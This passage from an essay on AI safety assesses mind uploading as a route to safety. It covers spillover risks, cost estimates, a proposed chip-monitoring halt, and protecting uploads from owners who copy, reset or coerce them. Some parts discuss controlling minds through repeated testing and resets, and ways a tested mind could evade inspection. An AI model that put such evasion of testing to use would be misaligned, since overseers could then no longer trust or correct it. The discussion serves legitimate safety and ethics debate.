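- Researchers could use machine learning to fill in whatever they don't understand about the brain. He thinks that would add abilities without adding humanity, so the result might act like a person for 30 seconds and then gradually become something else.
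- They could leave out the slow changes by which brains learn. The copy would then be about as useful as a language model, which already exists.
- They could work in secret until they had a complete upload. He doubts that so large a project could keep its methods from leaking for the many years it would take.

He concedes that AI has taken few ideas from neuroscience so far, but he thinks this is because neuroscience hasn't got very far. He cites Flourish as evidence that people would use such ideas if they could. The company has $500 million in funding, and one neuroscientist there wants to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

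Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, agrees with Benson-Tilsen about projects that aim for complete uploads but disagrees about mapping the brain's wiring. He thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, which would be dangerous for AI developers to discover. But he argues that they could study it in small samples of cortex, as many laboratories already do, so a map of the whole brain would add little to that danger.

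Byrnes wants the wiring map for what he calls the Steering Subsystem, the part of the brain that contains innate human drives. It consists of a few thousand groups of neurons with specialised jobs, such as tracking loneliness. If researchers could find out how people come to care about each other, they might be able to build an AI that cares about people too. He estimates that scientists carefully describe about ten of these groups a year, so describing them all would take centuries. The map would help them decide which groups to study first.

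Benson-Tilsen was less sure about mapping than about complete uploads, and said he would have to defer to Byrnes on some of the details. But he distrusts anyone who accepts a small acceleration of AI in exchange for progress on safety, because people have made that argument before, with bad results. Byrnes thinks the record is a reason to examine each proposal sceptically, not to reject them all.

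Byrnes has the stronger argument because he explains which knowledge would be dangerous and why his project would produce little of it. But his argument depends on the cortex and the drives being as separate as he thinks. It also does little to support work on uploads, since a working upload needs the cortex's learning algorithm as well as the drives.

### Late and expensive

Even if the research were harmless, uploads may come too late. Schons estimates that, if researchers first succeed with much smaller brains, the first convincing mouse emulation could arrive in the 2030s and cost about $1 billion. The first human emulation could follow by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the human emulation could easily take another 20 to 50 years. OpenAI, meanwhile, is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

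Advanced AI could speed up the development of uploads, but a 2026 memo on brain emulation and AI safety estimates that it would still take at least six months, and more realistically over a year. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature, and researchers would want to test the method on a mouse before destroying a human brain.

The memo's author also estimated that running an upload would take the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, mainly because the chips have to hold the state of every synapse in memory. That would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and the upload would run at no more than about five times human speed.

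The simulation's speed is limited because it has to update the neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all of the chips have to finish one step before any can begin the next. At five times human speed, each step can take 20 microseconds. Calculating the neurons' activity takes about 11 of those, which leaves some time for the chips to communicate. At ten times human speed, a step can take only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the calculation alone. At 1,000 times, a step can take only 0.1 microseconds, in which light travels 30 metres.

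At five times human speed, the four-year lead in Salamon's example becomes 20 subjective years instead of 4,000. That would still be valuable to a safety team, but running a single upload for those four calendar years would cost about $1.4 billion at the memo's middle estimate of $40,000 an hour. Each subjective hour of its work would cost about $8,000, or 40 times what the author assumes for a senior human professional.

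These are rough estimates based on current chips, and hardware may be very different by the 2040s. A simpler program might do the same thinking with perhaps a thousandth of the computation. But the author doubts that anyone could simplify an upload that far and still be confident it would behave like the same person over months or years. To train the simpler program, developers might have to run the full upload through years of experience, which would raise its own moral problems.

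Salamon had said her calculation required plentiful hardware, so the new figures don't refute her reasoning, but they make it hard to see how uploads could outpace AI developers who are free to keep working. The memo's author also questions whether uploads would be more trustworthy than AI by then, since researchers can inspect an AI's internal workings more easily than an upload's and will have spent much more effort testing the AI.

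### A halt first

MIRI responded to the shortage of time by making an international halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI its main policy goal in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024). According to a footnote, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then its two best-known researchers, don't think humanity should attempt to align such an AI at its current intelligence. They would rather enhance people first, for example by uploading them, and let the smarter people solve the problem. Soares has also suggested that regulators would find uploading easier to judge, because it is much clearer when an upload has succeeded than when it has become safe to resume work on AI.

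More recently, Yudkowsky and Soares have emphasized biology. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recommend using biotechnology to produce people a step or two beyond Einstein. They hope these people would stop mistaking a clever idea for a solution. Such people would still need years or decades, so Yudkowsky and Soares want AI companies to shut down first. They share some of Benson-Tilsen's worry about spillover. In a footnote to *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they warn that half-understood findings about how brains store thoughts might inspire AI researchers before the biologists can finish.

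Benson-Tilsen also favours enhancing people biologically. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he argues (as tsvibt, 2025) that making humanity less intelligent would not reduce the danger, and that our current level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the safest one, so more would probably help. Byrnes replies that smarter people would also get better at building dangerous AI. A halt to AI development would weaken that objection, but only while the halt lasted.

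If Schons's forecast is right, a halt that began now would have to last more than 20 years before the first human upload. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement between the United States and China describes how the two countries might enforce a halt. They would ban the largest AI training runs and move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. An upload that needed at least 10,000 H100s would therefore have to run under inspection. The agreement would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer, so its officials would have to decide which brain research does that, a question Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen could not settle.

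*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. MIRI answers that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a crisis. In 2026 it pointed to calls for a possible slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees. A slowdown would be much less than a 20-year halt. Byrnes considers it extremely unlikely that governments could stop the relevant basic research everywhere. Benson-Tilsen agrees that they couldn't stop it forever, but thinks treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay dangerous AI considerably.

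The memo's author put numbers on the value of preparing for a halt. Suppose a halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and uploads take T months to develop once it begins. Finishing Δ months sooner helps only if the halt would have collapsed during the months saved, which has a probability of roughly

hΔe^(−hT)

This probability is highest when h = 1/T, because a very stable halt would last long enough anyway and a very fragile one would end too soon. The author thinks that spending $100 million before advanced AI arrives would save about 0.3 months out of 12, so the probability is at most 0.9 per cent, and more realistically 0.3 per cent. The author also guesses that there is a 1 per cent chance that uploads would be useful and the world would also agree to a halt, and that having uploads in time would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying these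 figures gives a reduction in risk of about three in a million for the $100 million.

The calculation assumes that very capable AI will already exist and will do most of the work, which is why early spending saves so little time. If AI development halted before then, as MIRI wants, human researchers would have to do much more of the work, and starting early could save years.

People who expect no long halt in AI development have little reason to pursue uploads, because advanced AI would arrive first, and the research might speed it up. With a long halt, uploads in the late 2040s would be soon enough, and AI companies couldn't openly use what the neuroscientists learned. But the draft agreement works mainly by controlling chips, so the halt would be much harder to enforce if brain research showed how to build dangerous AI with far fewer chips.

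## What would protect an upload from whoever controls the hardware?

Suppose a contract lawyer called Simone has become an upload, and a company owns the computers she runs on. The company has a file containing everything that makes her Simone. It can copy the file without telling her, pause or delete her, restore yesterday's version, or edit her memories and moods. It can do all this on a machine that nobody else knows about.

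Ordinary people are partly safe from captors and bad employers because nobody can copy them or restore them to an earlier state. A kidnapped lawyer might escape, and her friends would notice that she was gone. If a thief copies an upload, the original is still at her desk, so nobody starts a search, and the copy has nowhere to run. Hanson (1994) pointed out in *If Uploads Come First* that someone could torture an upload without leaving physical evidence. The torturer could also get rid of the only witness by restoring an earlier version of the upload afterwards.

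If Simone, an uploaded lawyer, stopped working because her employer treated her badly, the company could restore her to Monday morning, before she lost patience, or run a copy that has never heard of the dispute. Even dying wouldn't free her if the company kept a backup. Running her faster would also make outside help less useful. At 1,000 times human speed, she would live through more than 80 years between an inspector's monthly visits.

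### Servers that nobody can see

A commenter on Wyeth's 2025 post about uploading by imitation thinks these powers would make a world of uploads very bad. People who want power over others could run private servers full of uploads and do anything to them undetected. A government could send inspectors, but the commenter thinks democracies stay stable partly because their people could feasibly overthrow the government. Uploads on private servers couldn't do that, so the law would gradually shift to suit those who can influence it. The commenter expects the same result if governments had armies of autonomous drones.

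Wyeth replied that nobody can predict an upload society in this much detail, and that people would do a huge amount of planning once uploading looked practical. The commenter wanted a plan now, because big differences in power have always invited abuse and uploading would allow bigger differences than ever.

The argument is worrying because it applies even if officials aren't cruel and merely respond to people who can cause them trouble. But most governments try to protect young children, who can't overthrow them either, because enough adults care. Animals have fared worse, and Wyeth himself mentioned that people have passed laws against animal cruelty and also built factory farms. So uploads who couldn't revolt might still have protection, but it would be least reliable where mistreating them was profitable.

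In an older LessWrong post, a writer who had just read Hanson's *The Age of Em* argued that, given enough time, some copy of any upload will almost certainly fall into the hands of a sadist, who may never let it go. The writer asked, half joking, why it wouldn't then be a kindness to destroy people's brains before anyone could scan them.

If the yearly risk of capture is a constant p, the chance that it has happened within n years is

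1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the risk of capture is one in a thousand each year, the chance of being captured at some point is about 63 per cent after 1,000 years and more than 99.99 per cent after 10,000. But if the risk starts at one in a thousand and falls by 1 per cent every year, as security and policing improve, the yearly risks add up to 0.1 over all time, and the chance of ever being captured is about 9.5 per cent. The risk has to fall fast enough, though. If it were one in a thousand divided by the number of years so far, the sum would grow without limit and capture would still be certain eventually.

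Copying makes this less reassuring. If Simone had 50 copies, each with an independent 9.5 per cent chance of capture, the chance of someone capturing at least one would be more than 99 per cent.

Another contributor noted that the same argument applies to people who stop ageing but never upload, and that few would conclude that someone should kill them first. People ran a real risk of capture and enslavement in times of tribal warfare, and many societies have since made that risk very small. The contributor added that if every possible event eventually happens, the captive should eventually escape.

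Hanson replied to the post that torture isn't usually profitable, so it would make up a small fraction of what uploads experience. The post's author answered that this would be little comfort to the copy being tortured. Running an upload on today's chips would cost far too much for most sadists, but the author expected it to become cheap, because a human brain runs on about 20 watts and an efficient upload might eventually do the same.

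### Cheap labour

Employers could exploit uploads without wanting to hurt anyone. In Hanson's 1994 account, someone offers to pay for a copy of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She agrees if the copy would earn enough to find life worth living, even if it started in debt for its own hardware. While wages stay above that level, she and others like her can keep agreeing to be copied, so wages for contract lawyers fall to roughly the lowest that any capable upload will accept. A large share of contract lawyers may then be copies of that upload. This can happen even though most people are unwilling to live like this, because a few willing people are enough.

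Hanson thinks the copies would rather be poor than not exist, so he doesn't consider this bad for them, and he expects total wealth to rise. He was more worried about theft. If pirates stole a single copy of an upload, millions of copies might end up "tortured into working as slaves".

Hanson argues in *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* that a minimum wage for uploads would make enslaving them more tempting. He applies the economist Paul Krugman's explanation of Russian serfdom, which is that enslaving a worker is profitable only if a free one would cost much more than food and shelter. If an upload costs $10 a year to run and earns $100, a secret slave is worth $90 a year. Hanson would let wages fall until there was hardly any profit in enslaving uploads.

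That might deter people who want cheap labour, though not people who enjoy cruelty. It would also leave free uploads with very little. One commenter thought an upload was already a slave if the hardware's owner would delete it for not working.

Hanson and his fellow economist Bryan Caplan argued about slavery after *The Age of Em* came out in 2016. Caplan expected most uploads to be slaves in effect, because humans would not see them as human and would choose which brains to copy. Slave owners usually have trouble finding out how hard a worker could work, but owners of uploads could give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, then threaten every other copy with pain unless it did as well. Caplan doubts that uploads would be conscious, and says that if they aren't, this would be a great outcome for humans. Most of the LessWrong writers think uploads would be conscious, which would make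 it a catastrophe.

Hanson answered in *The Future of Slavery* that control by threats of pain suited jobs like rowing galleys and picking cotton. Complex jobs depend more on motivation, and owners often let slaves who did such jobs make decisions and keep some of their earnings. He added in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so people would volunteer only if they expected decent treatment. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, doubted that humans could supervise fast uploads. Between an owner's daily checks, the uploads might experience three or four years.

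Hanson also argued that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, making up about 10 per cent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. The blogger Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, replied that Hanson's review was too quick and that some of its statements were wrong. The figure for the South is certainly wrong, since the 1860 census counted about a third of the people in the slave states as enslaved. The historical comparison is limited anyway, because no slave owner could run tests on copies of a worker or restore the worker to an earlier state.

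Hanson is probably right that slavery would be a poor way to run most of an upload economy. But he concedes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of one productive slave could fill every job where it was profitable. The terms that the first volunteers negotiated wouldn't protect a stolen copy, or any upload if the law later changed.

### Loyal copies

Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes uploads who would cooperate without being threatened. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related uploads willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group might save a worker's state when she is most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold. The group could also try different kinds of training on thousands or millions of copies,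 keep the best and delete the rest. Ordinary uploads would want to avoid deletion, so a competitive market would favour those who didn't mind.

The same methods could produce loyalty. The group would test a saved version of someone exhaustively, stage situations to see how she behaved, and inspect her software. It would run each copy for a short time, then replace it with a fresh one before its values could drift. A government could staff its police and army with copies of a single trusted person, with perhaps one copy watching each resident. The copies would start with no reason to mutiny, and any that developed one would soon be replaced. Shulman notes that such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or make a totalitarian state permanent.

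Hanson objected in *Shulman On Superorgs* that contracts could achieve most of this. Before copying herself, an upload could agree that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He also thought a group that kept restarting one person would lose what the copies learned in different jobs, since there may be no way to merge their minds. Members of a superorganism would still need enforceable property rights, partly to stop other uploads from enslaving them. *Imagining yourself as a digital person* suggests a kinder arrangement, in which temporary copies finish their task and retire to a pleasant virtual life, running very slowly to keep costs low.

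Contracts and superorganisms both rely on the copies' consent, which is hard to trust when someone has selected the copies for giving it. If an owner tries a million variations of Simone and keeps only those who cheerfully accept deletion, their cheerfulness mainly reflects the owner's selection.

### Locking the owner out

The simplest protection is for uploads to own the machines they run on. *Secure homes for digital people* (Christiano, 2021) discusses how to protect uploads with cryptography, and a commenter asked why uploads wouldn't just own their hardware. The reply was that this is "plan A". But people who think quickly will want to live close together to avoid delays in conversation, which probably means dense cities of computers that somebody else runs.

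One commenter proposed putting each upload on a chip and then blowing a fuse, so that nothing outside the chip could write to its memory. The upload could still learn, but nobody could edit it. A second commenter objected that an owner who could read the chip could copy the person onto an ordinary chip.

Christiano's design in *Secure homes for digital people* would stop the owner from reading the person too. Simone would live in a virtual home where she controls what she sees and hears and can pause herself at any time. Cryptographers would scramble the program that runs Simone and her home, so the company could run it without seeing how it works. A secret key inside the program protects her file. At each step the program checks the file's signature, decrypts the file, runs Simone for a moment, then encrypts and signs the result. If the company changes the file, the signature no longer matches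 and the program won't run her.

The company could still save the encrypted file and start Simone from the same moment a billion times, with different inputs, until she said what it wanted. To prevent this, Christiano adds a small tamper-resistant device with a counter. The device signs each input with the next number, and Simone accepts an input only if it has the number she expects, so the company can't get two different inputs signed for the same moment. Everyone has to trust the device's maker, although Christiano put the chance that a quantum computer could replace the device at 85 per cent or more.

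Christiano estimated that scrambling an upload's whole program with current methods would slow it down by a factor of about 10 billion. He thought better methods might cut this factor to 2, but that 10 or 10,000 was also plausible. Even a factor of 2 would matter if competition had pushed wages down to the cost of hardware, because unprotected uploads could do the same work for half the price. Christiano expects most digital people will never have this protection.

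It also wouldn't stop the company from deleting Simone or cutting her off from everyone else. One commenter said that being confined to one's virtual home would be solitary confinement. The counter also makes backups less useful, because a backup would have to receive every input since it was saved, in order, before it could accept a new one. Defenders of the scheme replied that a thief who couldn't make Simone work would have no reason to steal her. But another commenter warned that a thief might not need her file, and could use what she said to the outside world to train an AI to imitate her.

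Some LessWrong contributors would build the protection into the mind itself. One imagined designing an upload's access to its own experience so that a captor could delete the upload but not coerce it. The contributor recognised that the defence would need to be well hidden in the code, since a captor who found it could remove it. A captor could also look for an easier victim.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, think the danger depends largely on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if people can enforce their property rights in computing time, but more likely to destabilise international politics if computing time is easy to steal. They tentatively favour publishing the technology openly, which would make it safer if computers can be secured, but perhaps more dangerous if they can't.

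Good security protects Simone from thieves, but it protects her from the company only if she owns the computing time. If she doesn't, it also keeps out anyone who might try to rescue her.

### Inspectors and votes

Hanson thinks it might be very hard to find hidden slaves without continually inspecting every object that could contain a computer. Commenters on his post doubted that even this would work, because no general method can determine what every program does and an owner could encrypt the computation. Christiano's scheme would likewise hide Simone's thoughts from inspectors as well as from the company. Inspectors would have to rely on registering protected uploads and asking them how they were.

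Inspection would be easiest at first, while each upload needs a building full of chips. Once an upload can run on a desktop computer, inspectors would have to look almost everywhere. Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

They would also need a law to enforce. Hanson advised in 1994 against treating uploads as property or keeping them apart from everyone else. He thought uploads would be less likely to revolt if they lived, worked and traded alongside ordinary people. This gives humans a selfish reason to grant them rights, but a weaker one if owners can make revolt impossible. Bradley and Saad observe in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) that nobody yet has an incentive to discount the interests of emulations, because useful ones are not imminent. That is a good reason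 to write the law before anyone owns an upload.

Votes could give uploads some of the influence that the commenter on Wyeth's post thought they would lack. But if every upload had a vote, a rich candidate could make a million copies of himself before an election, while allowing one vote per original person would force a million copies to share it even after they had lived apart for years. Hanson suggested that large families of copies could choose representatives in the legislature. None of these rules would help if an owner could keep restoring voters to an earlier state until they supported the owner's candidate, so votes would give uploads little protection without something like Christiano's counter.

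Wyeth would rely more on the early uploads themselves. He wants to be one of them and help shape the culture, laws and technology of later uploads. This might work if the early uploads owned their hardware and used their head start to build the other protections. But if a company or a government owned the hardware, the first uploads would be the least protected, because they would be running before those protections existed.

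### Testing people for safety

Some people who wanted uploads to come first were counting on the same powers that make abuse possible. Salamon listed as an advantage of uploads that researchers could test someone, restart them from the beginning, retest them, and fit them into carefully designed roles. She illustrated this with a picture of the Panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching, and called it "sort of a dystopic vision". She joked that Big Brother could reboot people to keep their goals in place, and acknowledged that moral objections might rule out the whole approach.

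Bradley and Saad describe what such testing might be like for the person being tested. In their story, a company builds an emulation called Emma by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she is not an upload of any one person. The company repeatedly tricks her into thinking she has escaped. When she makes a choice it dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. It makes her feel fear or anxiety when she has unwanted thoughts, until she stops having them. It also finds she does office work best when she believes she has just come back from a nice vacation. She lives through about 10 million subjective years of this refinement before her first limited release.

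Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning minds like Emma, and that developers should wait until they can do so without wronging those minds. They don't claim that developers could never do this. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a recent assessment of uploads as a route to safer AI, doesn't address whether uploads would have moral status, so it leaves out the possibility of wronging them.

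An upload of a particular person should need much less of this treatment than Emma, since the main argument for uploads is that they start with human values. If those values are enough to make uploads trustworthy, researchers have little reason to keep resetting them. Otherwise, the plan relies on resets for much of the safety that human values were supposed to provide, and researchers would have to treat people roughly as the company treats Emma.

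Consent might reduce the conflict. Christiano's design lets an upload authorise extra copies of herself, so she could agree to a fixed number of tests and refuse the rest. But a test she knows about in advance reveals less, and an upload with something to hide could refuse to be tested.
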